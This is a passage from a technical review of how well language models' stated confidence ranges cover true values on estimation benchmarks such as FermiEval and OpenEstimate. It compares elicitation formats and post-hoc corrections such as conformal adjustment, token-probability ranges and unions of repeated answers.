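The questions in that study mostly had answers that a model could know or calculate. Epstein and colleagues ran the test on estimation problems instead. Their benchmark, FermiEval, dates from October 2025 and uses 500 Science Olympiad questions for testing. They asked for ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The main models were small commercial ones that have since been superseded: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. (The text names Grok-3-mini, but the results list Grok 4 Fast without reasoning.)

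On average, the 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so these differences are not much larger than the noise. Three open-weight models were also overconfident.

The interval scores, where lower is better, can help show whether the ranges improved. The penalty for each order of magnitude by which a range misses is 20 at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level, so a model that simply repeated its 90% ranges when asked for 99% would see its score rise at most tenfold. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, that would have meant a rise from 31 to at most 310. Its score rose to 322, so repeating the old ranges would have been slightly better. The Grok model would also have done better by repeating its ranges, since it scored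 319 and repetition would have given at most 289. GPT-4o-mini scored 238, below its limit of 279, so it may have widened some ranges usefully even though its coverage barely changed.

The scores also suggest that many misses were large. If GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges were two orders of magnitude wide on average, its score of 27.9 implies that its misses averaged 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A few enormous errors could account for much of this average.

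### The prompt and the answer key

The FermiEval prompt is unusual in three ways. It requires both bounds to be whole powers of ten. It allows the two bounds to be the same power if the model puts at least the stated share of its probability on that power. It also requires a reply of under 256 tokens, which leaves room for only brief reasoning.

Rounding bounds to whole powers of ten can hide small changes in a range. Suppose a model thinks the answer is 10^5 with a probability of 60%, 10^4 or 10^6 with 18% each, and 10^3 or 10^7 with 2% each. The range from 10^4 to 10^6 has a probability of 96%, so it is the right response to requests for both 90% and 95% confidence. Only a request for 99% requires a wider range. Flat coverage between two neighbouring confidence levels therefore doesn't prove a fault. But rounding should make the ranges too wide, so it can't explain coverage of 64% at the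 99% level.

Zero-width ranges are riskier because they leave no room for rounding. If the true value is 3 × 10^5, the nearest power of ten is 10^5. A model that estimates 3.5 × 10^5, rounds it to 10^6 and gives that as both bounds would miss, although its estimate is only about 17% too high. Epstein and colleagues don't report how often the models gave zero-width ranges. The limit on length may have made the estimates worse, but it applied equally at every confidence level.

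Errors in the answer key could also limit coverage, because a wrong value in the key may lie outside any sensible range. Epstein and colleagues print four example questions. For the one about covering Pennsylvania with pennies, the key's 10^13 is too low by a factor of about 30, so a model that correctly answers "10^14 to 10^15" is marked wrong. Another example asks how many feet of labels it would take to wrap enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool. A pool of 2,500 cubic metres holds about 2 million cans, which need about 2.1 million feet of labels, in agreement with the key's 10^6.

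Errors in the answer keys could explain the whole shortfall at 99% only if about a third of the keys were wrong by enough to matter. That seems unlikely, since one of the corrections Epstein and colleagues later applied brought GPT-4o-mini to 90% on the same questions.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory to explain why coverage stops rising. They assume that a model has a sensible probability distribution over the answer but can access only a slice of it per query. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position is random. The model sets its bounds as if the slice were the whole distribution.

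The predicted coverage follows in a few steps. Let I be the share of the belief that lies below the slice, and let α be the probability that the range should leave out, such as 0.10 for a 90% range. The model cuts off half of α at each end of the slice, so in terms of the full belief its bounds lie at

lower bound: I + β × α/2

upper bound: I + β × (1 − α/2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the probability inside the range:

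coverage = β × (1 − α) = β × confidence level

For example, with a β of 0.65, a slice might run from the 20% quantile of the full belief to the 85% quantile. A 90% range then cuts 3.25 points from each end and runs from 23.25% to 81.75%, which contains 58.5% of the probability. The position of the slice makes no difference. (One line of the published proof divides by β instead of multiplying, which must be a slip, because it would give a coverage of 138% here.)

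As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches its maximum, β. The table compares this prediction for GPT-4o-mini with two simpler ones. The third row shows the prediction if the model's ranges were 54% as wide as they should be at every level, and the last row shows the prediction if it gave the same range whatever level was requested.

| | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed coverage | 63% | 59% | 64% |
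| Perception tunnel, β = 0.65 | 58.5% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Ranges 54% as wide as needed | 63% | 71% | 84% |
| Same range at every level | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The data rule out the explanation that the ranges are too narrow by a constant factor. They can't distinguish the tunnel explanation from the possibility that the model ignores the requested confidence level, because the tunnel predicts a rise of only six points between 90% and 99%, and the observed figures vary by almost as much.

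They are easy to tell apart at lower confidence levels. Whatever the value of β, even if it varies by question, the theory implies that coverage at 60% should be 60/95 of the coverage at 95%. For GPT-4o-mini's plain answers in the study by Bahaj and colleagues, that would be 13% on FinQA, 38% on the medical questions and 42% on MMLU. The observed figures were 17%, 60% and 69%. The theory also rules out coverage above the requested level, yet this model covered 81% of the MMLU answers when asked for 60%.

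The theory assumes a smooth spread of belief, whereas a model knows some exam answers exactly. A defender could fairly discount the results on MMLU and the medical questions for this reason, but less so those on FinQA, where the model knew very little. A better test would be to run FermiEval again at the 50% level, where the tunnel theory predicts coverage of about a third. If the model ignores the requested level, coverage would stay above 60%.

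In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues describe a more concrete version, in which the tunnel is the model's own reasoning. Once a model has written that a city has 2,000 restaurants, its range may reflect only the uncertainty in the remaining steps. They measure the effect as the average drop in uncertainty about the answer after the model writes its reasoning. But sound reasoning should also reduce uncertainty, so a drop doesn't by itself show overconfidence. In the other study, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage.

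### Why the ranges stay the same

Two things need explaining: coverage is too low at high levels, and it hardly changes with the level. They may have different causes.

Habit is the simplest explanation for the flatness. A model may give a range of the usual width for the kind of quantity in the question, largely regardless of the percentage requested. The copied ranges in Braun's study are an extreme case. Bahaj and colleagues saw something similar when they added hints such as "I think the answer should be", followed by a random range near the correct answer. The hints raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on FinQA from 18% to 50%, but coverage was still nearly the same at the 60% and 95% confidence levels.

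In *Do we measure overconfidence?*, Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016) found a similar habit in people, whose own confidence in their ranges did not depend on the confidence level the experimenters had requested.

The habit may come from the training text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Much of the training text gives ranges at 95%, and many of those ranges are narrow because they cover only sampling error. Ranges at 60% are rare by comparison, and a text seldom gives several levels for the same quantity, so a model has few examples of how width should change. This explanation is plausible, but neither Bahaj and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues compared the ranges with training text.

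A model's inability to detect its own errors would explain its low coverage. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) suggests that models have no internal way to detect what their training data left out. In that study, people's overconfidence shrank as they became less certain, while the models' overconfidence grew. Recurring errors are especially hard to notice. In Hobor and colleagues' tests on American health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, when the true median was 40.3%. Asking again may not help. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further answers all agreed with the first in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

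These recurring errors are a problem for the tunnel theory, which assumes that the full belief is sound and only the slice is too narrow. If a model is sure of something false, seeing the whole belief won't help. A model also may not have one coherent belief to slice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when models rated the four options of a multiple-choice question, their confidences added up to between 135% and 315%. The totals were higher when the experimenters presented the answer as the model's own than when they attributed it to the user.

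There is some evidence on the other side. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), researchers trained a small program that could read a model's hidden states and predict how widely its numerical answers would vary. So a model's internal state contains more information about spread than a single answer reveals. But the researchers compared the predictions with the model's other answers, not with the true values, and a model that makes the same mistake every time has little spread even when its error is large.

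Not knowing how wrong it tends to be can't explain why a model's ranges stay about the same width when more confidence is asked for. An estimator with the same ignorance can still make its 95% range 2.3 times as wide as its 60% range. Newer models have improved more at widening their ranges than at coverage, which is how often the ranges contain the true value. The three that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels did widen their ranges, though not enough. In the data-analysis tests by Leban and colleagues, only 39% of 2,231 95% ranges contained the true value.

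## Asking for two bounds, several quantiles or a whole distribution

Instead of a range, a user can ask for several quantiles, a mean with a standard deviation, or the parameters of a named distribution. All of these can express the same belief. For example, each could describe an estimate that about 100,000 people are in the air over Europe, with a 90% range from 10,000 to a million and uncertainty that follows a bell curve on the log scale.

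| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Two bounds at 90% | 10,000 and 1,000,000 |
| Quantiles at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% | 10,000; 39,000; 100,000; 257,000; 1,000,000 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 266,000 and 658,000 |
| Log-normal distribution | μ = 11.5, σ = 1.40 |

A reader who knows something about air traffic can judge the first two answers at a glance, but probably not the last one. The main comparison of the formats comes from *OpenEstimate* (Marzoev and colleagues, 2025), a test in which models estimated 178 statistics about salaries, company funding and health. Its prompts also show the different mistakes a model can make in each format.

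### Two bounds

Two bounds and a confidence level are enough to calculate coverage and the interval score. They don't show which part of the range is most likely by the model's estimate, so Hobor and colleagues also asked for a best value. A user can then see whether the range is symmetric around that value on an ordinary scale (10% to 30% around 20%) or on a log scale (10% to 40% around 20%).

Models sometimes fail to give even three usable numbers. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on about a quarter of the questions at every effort setting, and GPT-5 mini failed on 21% to 34%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model always answered. Most of the failures were refusals or requests for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues consider appropriate when a model is unsure.

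Two bounds also can't show that a belief has two peaks. A model may be unsure whether "Montreal" means the city, with under 2 million people, or the metropolitan area, with more than 4 million. A range from 1.7 to 4.8 million covers both readings, but it suggests that 3 million is a likely answer, even though 3 million is unlikely under either reading.

### Several quantiles

OpenEstimate's quantile prompt asks for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The 25% and 75% quantiles bound a 50% range, and the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% range, so a reader can check one answer at two confidence levels. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 90% range should be 2.4 times as wide as the 50% range, so a reader can also spot a model that hardly widens its range when the confidence level rises.

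One of the examples in the prompt gets this wrong. For a city's average summer temperature, it gives the quantiles as 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees and calls the distribution normal (a bell curve). A normal distribution with 25% and 75% quantiles of 24 and 28 has 5% and 95% quantiles of 21.1 and 30.9. A model that imitated the even spacing would make its 90% ranges 18% too narrow. Models sometimes imitate examples, as Braun's small GPT-3 models did.

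Quantiles can also be checked for consistency without knowing the true answers. In 2026, an independent researcher asked six models for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the number of species in nested groups of birds, such as genera within families and families within orders. A family cannot have fewer species than one of its genera, so each quantile for the family should be at least as high as the same quantile for the genus. If a model gives 45, 50 and 60 for a genus and 40, 48 and 55 for its family, the two answers contradict each other.

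The researcher asked about each group in a separate session so that the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. None of the six models put its quantiles in the wrong order, but some of the weaker ones gave inconsistent sizes for nested groups. By the researcher's count, Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent and right in 22 of 28 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 54 questions per model, the test was far too small to rank the best models. The researcher estimated that separating those two would take more than 3,000 questions.

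Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than the others on groups that biologists agree about. Opus 4.8 did better on disputed ones such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks that taxonomists have been revising. Some of the error on the disputed groups may come from the question, which didn't specify which list of species was the answer key.

The same check works for any nested counts, such as the number of restaurants in a city and in one of its districts. Passing it is weak evidence of accuracy, though. If a genus has 50 species and its family has 250, a model can be badly wrong about both numbers and still get their order right.

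### A mean and a standard deviation

The standard deviation is a familiar measure of spread, and for a bell curve it is easy to turn into a range. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The mean and standard deviation are much harder to interpret when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the table above, the mean is 2.7 times the median, and the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A model would have to do some algebra to get from "about 100,000, give or take a factor of ten" to those figures.

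The range also depends on which distribution the reader assumes. OpenEstimate's prompt for this format includes an example about the average revenue of small businesses, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150, in thousands of dollars. The example specifies a log-normal distribution, which gives a 90% range of 86 to 534. A reader who assumes a bell curve gets 3 to 497. If the standard deviation is more than about 0.6 times the mean, the bell curve's lower bound falls below zero, which is impossible for revenue.

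Some researchers take only the central estimate from the model. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method that combines a model's judgments about separate pieces of evidence, takes the standard deviation from a fixed table instead. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a method for guessing a new user's preferences before any data are available, shows why this might be preferable. On a set of travel choices, the researchers had to widen the model's stated ranges by a factor of about 16 before they worked as well as one fixed spread for everything. Even then the stated ranges never did significantly better, so their widths seem to have added nothing useful.

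*LEAP* also rejects likely scale errors. When it has a trusted starting distribution based on data, it discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from the mean, on the assumption that the model probably mixed up units or confused one quantity with another. On a linear scale, this rule can miss estimates that are far too low. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, it rejects anything above 300 but accepts 0.1, which is a thousand times too low but only two standard deviations from the mean. For positive quantities, the rule should use logarithms.

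### The parameters of a named distribution

A named distribution with its parameters describes the whole belief, so anyone can calculate any range from it or combine it with data. But the parameters are often not in the same units as the quantity, which can turn a sensible estimate into an absurd one.

The log-normal distribution has two parameters: μ, the natural logarithm of the median, and σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If a model estimates a median of 30 dollars, it has to enter μ = ln 30, or about 3.4. If it enters 30 instead, the median becomes e^30 dollars, or about 10 trillion, so the format introduces an error of more than eleven orders of magnitude even though the model's estimate was right.

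A median of 10 trillion dollars is at least easy to spot as an error. If the model uses the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm, it enters 1.48, and the median becomes e^1.48, or 4.39 dollars. That is too low by a factor of about seven but could pass for a real price.

A mistake in σ distorts the range without changing the median. With σ = 0.5, the 90% range runs from 13 to 68 dollars. If the model enters 15, as though σ were a margin of 15 dollars, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 trillion dollars and the lower bound falls to less than a billionth of a dollar. This range will contain the true value, so a score based only on coverage would count the mistake as a success.

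OpenEstimate uses the beta distribution for shares between 0 and 1. Its two parameters behave roughly like counts of people who do and don't have some property. Values of 6 and 4 give a mean of 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, while 60 and 40 give the same mean with a standard deviation of about 5 points. A model that gets only the ratio of the parameters right can therefore report the correct mean with a standard deviation about a third of what it should be.

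Units can cause trouble in any format. Marzoev and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B but left it out of their analysis because it misread the instructions about units and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than that of the other models. One of the prompts includes a warning that 3.5 million dollars, expressed in millions, is 3.5 and not 3,500,000. A model that gives a company's funding in dollars instead of millions is off by six orders of magnitude, even if the amount is exactly right. Excluding Llama 3 8B makes sense in a study of models' knowledge, but the published results therefore understate how often this kind of prompt produces scale errors. In *Agentic-Priors*, the older model Gemma 3 12B gave implausibly large amounts of money and did worse on two datasets than starting with no information. Its successor, Gemma 4, did not have this problem.

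It is safer to ask for quantiles in plain units, such as dollars, and let software calculate the parameters. For a log-normal distribution, μ is the natural logarithm of the 50% quantile, and σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 95% quantile to the 5% quantile, divided by 3.29. The quantiles for Europe's air passengers give σ = ln(100)/3.29 = 1.40, as in the table.

### OpenEstimate's baseline of five samples

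Marzoev and colleagues calculated their statistics from records in Glassdoor (salaries), PitchBook (company funding) and NHANES, an American health survey. They chose averages and proportions for specific groups, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. The models gave a distribution for each statistic instead of a single number.

To judge how much the models knew, Marzoev and colleagues compared their estimates with estimates from small samples of the real records. If individual salaries have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the average of five salaries estimates the true mean with a standard error of about 9,000 dollars. With thirty salaries, the standard error is about 3,700 dollars.

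The table shows how often distributions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, beat the samples in OpenEstimate. In the last two columns, the model's distribution was combined with the same samples and compared with the samples alone.

| Subject | Model against 5 samples | Model against 30 samples | Model plus 5 against 5 | Model plus 30 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 39.1% | 8.7% | 71.7% | 45.7% |
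| Company funding | 60.0% | 38.3% | 71.7% | 56.7% |
| Health | 69.9% | 35.6% | 76.7% | 50.7% |

With roughly sixty questions per subject, each percentage has a standard error of about six points, and only the health result is clearly better than five samples. On average error instead of wins, most of the six models tested were no better than five samples, and some were significantly worse. A model can win most comparisons and still have a larger average error if it misses badly on a few questions.

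The model's distribution helped alongside five sampled salaries but not alongside thirty. Overconfidence is one possible reason. The standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared standard deviation. If a model states a standard deviation half as large as it should be, its guess gets four times the correct weight.

To check calibration, Marzoev and colleagues divided each distribution into quarters of equal probability and counted how often the true value fell into each. Every quarter should contain 25% of the true values. Across the three subjects, too many fell into the lowest quarter, which means the models tended to overestimate. On company funding, too many also fell into the highest quarter, a sign that the distributions were too narrow.

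Hobor and colleagues also used NHANES, but they found that models' estimates of health percentages were far too low rather than too high. The two studies used different models and different statistics from the survey, so a correction learned from one set of questions may push estimates the wrong way on another.

The standard deviations were too small even for the best models. On salaries and health, over 80% of the true values lay within two standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. On company funding, it took three standard deviations to reach 80%. A model's uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on health questions, but not reliably on salaries or company funding.

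### Which settings mattered

Marzoev and colleagues then varied the settings for o4-mini and GPT-4o, which has no separate thinking stage. They changed the format, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the question), and either the temperature or the reasoning effort. None of these changes affected accuracy much.

The format did affect calibration. GPT-4o was best calibrated when asked for quantiles, and o4-mini when asked directly for the distribution's parameters. In both cases, the better format produced wider distributions. Widening an overconfident model's ranges improves its calibration, so this doesn't show that either format reflected the model's knowledge more accurately. Two models are also too few to conclude that reasoning models in general should be asked for parameters and other models for quantiles.

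The formats also came with different instructions. For a bell curve, the parameters are the mean and the standard deviation, so the model gives the same two quantities in two of the three formats. Any difference between those two formats on bell-curve questions must come from the rest of the prompt or from chance. Under the parameter prompt, the model has to propose at least three pairs of values, work out their 68% and 95% ranges, and consider what those ranges imply. The prompt for a mean and standard deviation doesn't include this step. Someone who wants wider ranges could try adding it to any format.

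The system prompts had a negligible effect. The standard one for company funding is "You are a helpful assistant", and those for the other two subjects add only that the assistant can answer questions about the labour market or human health. The detailed guidance was in the request itself, which told the model to list known facts, note the limits of its information and reflect on its uncertainty, so a different system prompt had little to add. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a user gives a model advice about ranges that it would otherwise not have received.

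### How the way of asking changes people's ranges

The way people are asked for a range greatly affects how overconfident they are. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarises a 2004 experiment by Soll and Klayman, who asked some people for an 80% range and others for two separate bounds, each with 90% confidence. The two requests should produce the same range, because both leave a 10% chance that the truth is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. But people were more overconfident when they gave a single range. In one comparison, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%.

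Soll and Klayman suggested that people who have to produce two estimates draw on more evidence, because they think separately about why the value might be low and why it might be high. The wish to be informative, which Yaniv and Foster noticed, may also play a part. A narrow range sounds like a better answer to "What is the range?", but a high number is just as informative as a low one in answer to "What number are you 90% sure it doesn't exceed?"

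Other formats avoid asking for bounds at a fixed confidence level. Haran, in a dissertation on overprecision, divided the possible values into intervals and had people give a probability for each one. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were that the range contained the true value. Their 80% ranges contained it 68% of the time. The researchers call this a substantial improvement over earlier studies, but those studies had different experts and questions.

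Nobody seems to have published Soll and Klayman's comparison for language models, though it would take little work to run. A researcher could ask for a 90% range in one group of conversations, for a value that the truth has a 95% chance of exceeding in a second group, and for a value that the truth has a 95% chance of staying below in a third. The results could differ from those for people. Most of a model's error recurs every time it answers the same question, so both bounds may start from the same wrong estimate even in separate conversations, and the ranges could get wider but still miss the true value.

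A related experiment suggests that asking for more detail can backfire. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates of a probability, with or without a weight for each. In one printed example, the question was how likely a keen birdwatcher is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

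On questions for which Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. Using or ignoring the weights for the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights must have made the estimates themselves worse. Jhang also found that smaller response scales increased the error, so coarse formats such as the whole-number exponents that Epstein and colleagues required could also increase it.

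Asking for probabilities across possible answers, the format closest to Haran's, has had mixed results. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which models distributed a total probability of 1 over candidate answers. This improved calibration on several question sets, especially for smaller models, but worsened it for Qwen3 4B on olympiad mathematics. Models also have difficulty making the probabilities add up to 1. For three options that covered every possibility, Jhang got somewhat better probabilities by letting the model state them freely and then rescaling them to total 1, though without a confirmed gain in accuracy. These were all choices between listed answers. For an unknown quantity, the experimenter would also have to choose the intervals, preferably one for each power of ten, with the lowest and highest left open-ended, because a list that stops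 at a million implies that the answer is probably smaller.

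## Correcting the ranges after the model has answered

Qin and Andriushchenko stated the confidence level in the prompt, but the 90% ranges they got from GPT-5.4 contained the truth only 75% of the time. A user can widen such ranges afterwards. To decide by how much, the user needs information beyond the prompt, such as similar questions with known answers, several answers to the same question, or the model's probabilities and hidden states. A developer can also train the model to give better ranges from the start.

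### Conformal adjustment, step by step

Conformal adjustment uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges should be. Epstein and colleagues applied a standard version to their Fermi problems:

1. Ask the model for ranges on n questions with known answers.
2. Score each range by the distance from the truth to the nearest bound, in orders of magnitude. The score is positive if the truth lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside.
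3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, multiply n + 1 by the confidence level, round up, and take the score at that position.
4. Move both bounds of every new range outwards by that amount.

Suppose a model has given 90% ranges for nine questions with known answers. Each range's score is the distance, in powers of ten, from the truth to the nearest end of the range, and it is negative if the truth lies inside. A range of 10^5 to 10^6 scores 0.3 if the truth is 10^6.3, and a range of 10^3 to 10^5 scores −0.4 if the truth is 10^3.4. Sorted, the nine scores are −0.9, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so three of the ranges missed. The correction for 90% coverage is the ninth score, 1.2, because (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9. If the model then answers a new question with "10^4 to 10^5", moving each end outward by 1.2 powers of ten gives a range of 10^2.8 to 10^6.2, or about 630 to 1.6 million.

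The n + 1 includes the new question, which also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new question comes from the same mix as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The adjusted range misses the true answer only if the new score is above 1.2, in the top place, and the chance of that is one in ten. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or on how bad the original ranges were. If the original ranges were too wide, the chosen score would be negative and the adjustment would narrow them.

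The same rule sets a minimum number of known answers, because the position in step 3 can't be higher than n. A 90% range needs at least 9 known answers, a 95% range 19, and a 99% range 99. More is better, because the guarantee is an average over the sets of known questions the user could have picked. With nine known answers, there is a 13% chance that the true coverage of the adjusted 90% ranges is below 80%. With 500, coverage typically stays within one or two points of 90%.

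### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over similar questions. Suppose a model's adjusted ranges contain the truth every time on questions about populations and 80% of the time on questions about obscure industries. If the questions are split evenly between the two, coverage is 90%, as promised. But someone who asks about an obscure industry gets a range that is right only 80% of the time, and cannot tell this from the adjustment. If four in five questions are about industries, overall coverage falls to 84%.

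A change in the mix of inputs can also make the ranges too wide. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, reports a test in which an adjustment learned from short conversations was applied to long ones. The 90% bounds held 98.8% of the time, so the system would have turned down work it could have accepted.

In that study, updating the adjustment as outcomes came in brought coverage back to 90.0%. The usual rule widens the next range a good deal after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit, with the two steps sized to cancel out when one range in ten misses. This only works if the true value becomes known soon after each answer, as it does with running costs and some news forecasts but not with most Fermi problems, where it never becomes known.

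Another approach gives more weight to questions with known answers that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, and reports better coverage than the standard method when the known and new questions came from different MMLU subjects. For estimates, similarity of meaning may be a poor guide. "How many dentists are there in Chicago?" and "How many dentists are there in Chad?" are close in meaning, but a model probably knows much more about the first.

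### Results on Fermi problems

Epstein and colleagues learned the adjustment from 500 Science Olympiad questions and tested it on another 500. Coverage came close to the requested level for all the models they adjusted. The table shows the interval score averaged over the three commercial models, and lower scores are better.

| Confidence level | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25.2% |
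| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 27.8% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59.4% |

The abstract gives the fall at 99% as 54%. That matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone, whose score fell from 237.57 to 108.98, so the headline figure probably describes only that model.

The adjusted 99% ranges have the right coverage, but they may be of little use. Epstein and colleagues note that the vast majority of the answers lie between 10^-20 and 10^40. Giving that range for every question, without reading any of them, would produce a width of 60. If 1% of the answers lay outside it, by 20 orders of magnitude on average, the penalty would add 0.01 × 20 × 200 = 40, for a score of 100, which is better than the 118.8 in the table. The true figure depends on how extreme the outlying answers are, and Epstein and colleagues don't report such a baseline. One would be useful because conformal adjustment can achieve perfect coverage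 even when a model's answers carry no information about the questions.

The adjustment is also coarse because the format uses whole powers of ten for both the bounds and the answer key. The scores are therefore whole numbers, and the smallest widening is a factor of ten at each end. Every range gets the same widening, even for questions that are easy for the model.

### Widening in proportion

Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its own width. They divided the distance between the truth and the model's best estimate by the width of the range, and took q, the required quantile of these ratios. The new range extends q times the old width on either side of the best estimate. If q is 3, an estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% becomes 8% to 32%. This method makes sense if a model gives wider ranges when it knows less. It can't widen the zero-width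 ranges that the FermiEval prompt allows, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The adjustment raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort setting and dataset. Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, this makes the ranges 4 to 10 times as wide as the ones the models gave, not two to five times as they conclude, because the adjusted range extends q times the original width in both directions. In the example above, it grows from 4 points to 24, a factor of six.

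They learned each adjustment from 30% of the questions in a group, at most 30 questions and fewer where a model had refused to answer. With so few questions, the 95% rule always selects the largest ratio, so the model's worst answer set the width of every range in the group. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but the 95% guarantee requires 19. They also warn that an adjustment learned from some groups of people may not carry over to others.

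### Ranges from token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build ranges without asking the model for a range. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer with only a whole number, the exponent of ten, and took the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, then collected exponents, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the requested level. The range runs from the lowest to the highest exponent collected.

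| Level | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated range | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 237.57 | 191.03 |

Coverage rose sharply at every level, but the score at 90% got worse, rising by 5.4. Unless the remaining misses were larger in total, the ranges must have widened by at least 5.4 orders of magnitude on average. The way the range is built could explain this. Suppose the model gives 10^5 a probability of 60%, 10^6 25%, 10^12 6% and 10^4 5%. The first two add up to 85%, so the method also needs the third to reach 90%, and including it stretches the range by six orders of magnitude, to 10^5 to 10^12. At 99%, where the penalty for a miss is ten times as large as at 90%, the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

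Conformal adjustment scored better at all three levels, with 20.78, 42.68 and 108.98 for the same model. The basic version of the token-probability method has the advantage of needing no known answers, though Epstein and colleagues also describe a version that flattens or sharpens the probabilities to suit the training questions. But the method doesn't guarantee coverage, and few companies reveal enough of the probabilities. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the three commercial models for which the researchers could get the top 20 probabilities.

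The method also relies on the first token of the answer, so the model can't write out its working first. If the model writes a negative exponent as a minus sign followed by a digit, the first token doesn't show which exponent it is.

### Ranges from repeated answers

You can ask a model the same question many times and use the spread of its answers as a range. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of forty answers gives a rough 90% range. Epstein and colleagues describe a version that also tunes the sampling temperature until coverage is right on questions with known answers, but they didn't test it because generating so many answers would have cost too much.

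Most of a model's error is the same in every answer, so a range built from repeated answers is too narrow. If the errors are normally distributed and vary between answers as little as in the median model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, a 90% range built this way would contain the truth only about 40% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for repeated ranges, but it depends on their perception-tunnel theory, in which each answer reflects a randomly placed slice of the model's full belief. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, the lower bound of a 90% range falls between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full belief. One lower bound in twenty falls below the 5% quantile of the full belief, so the 5% quantile of many lower bounds is the correct lower bound. Similarly, the 95% quantile of many upper bounds is the correct upper bound. The proof is sound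 and holds for a slice of any size. But it requires the ranges to vary widely between answers and the full belief to be accurate, and the recurring errors suggest that neither condition generally holds.

### Unions and averages

Bahaj and colleagues tested several ways of combining ranges from GPT-4o-mini. The union runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. The average runs from the mean lower bound to the mean upper bound. They combined either three ranges given at the same confidence level or nine given at various levels. The table shows coverage in per cent, averaged over the levels.

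| Questions | Single range | Average of three | Union of three | Average of nine | Union of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.3 | 18.7 | 33.9 | 19.2 | 55.0 |
| Medical | 60.3 | 56.5 | 70.6 | 53.2 | 81.8 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 65.2 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 84.6 |

Averaging helped slightly on FinQA and lowered coverage on the other two sets. It can lower coverage when many ranges are narrow. If the truth is 3 and the model answers "3 to 3" twice and "4 to 6" once, the average runs from 3.3 to 4 and misses, although two of the three ranges were right. Giving wider ranges more weight lowered coverage for three MMLU ranges from 65% to 58% and changed little in the other cases. Giving narrower ranges more weight lowered coverage in every case, and it fell to 34% for nine MMLU ranges.

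The union can't have lower coverage than the ranges it combines, but it gained little. If three MMLU ranges missed independently of one another, at least one would contain the truth 97% of the time. The union contained it only 76% of the time, which is more evidence that a model tends to miss the same questions repeatedly.

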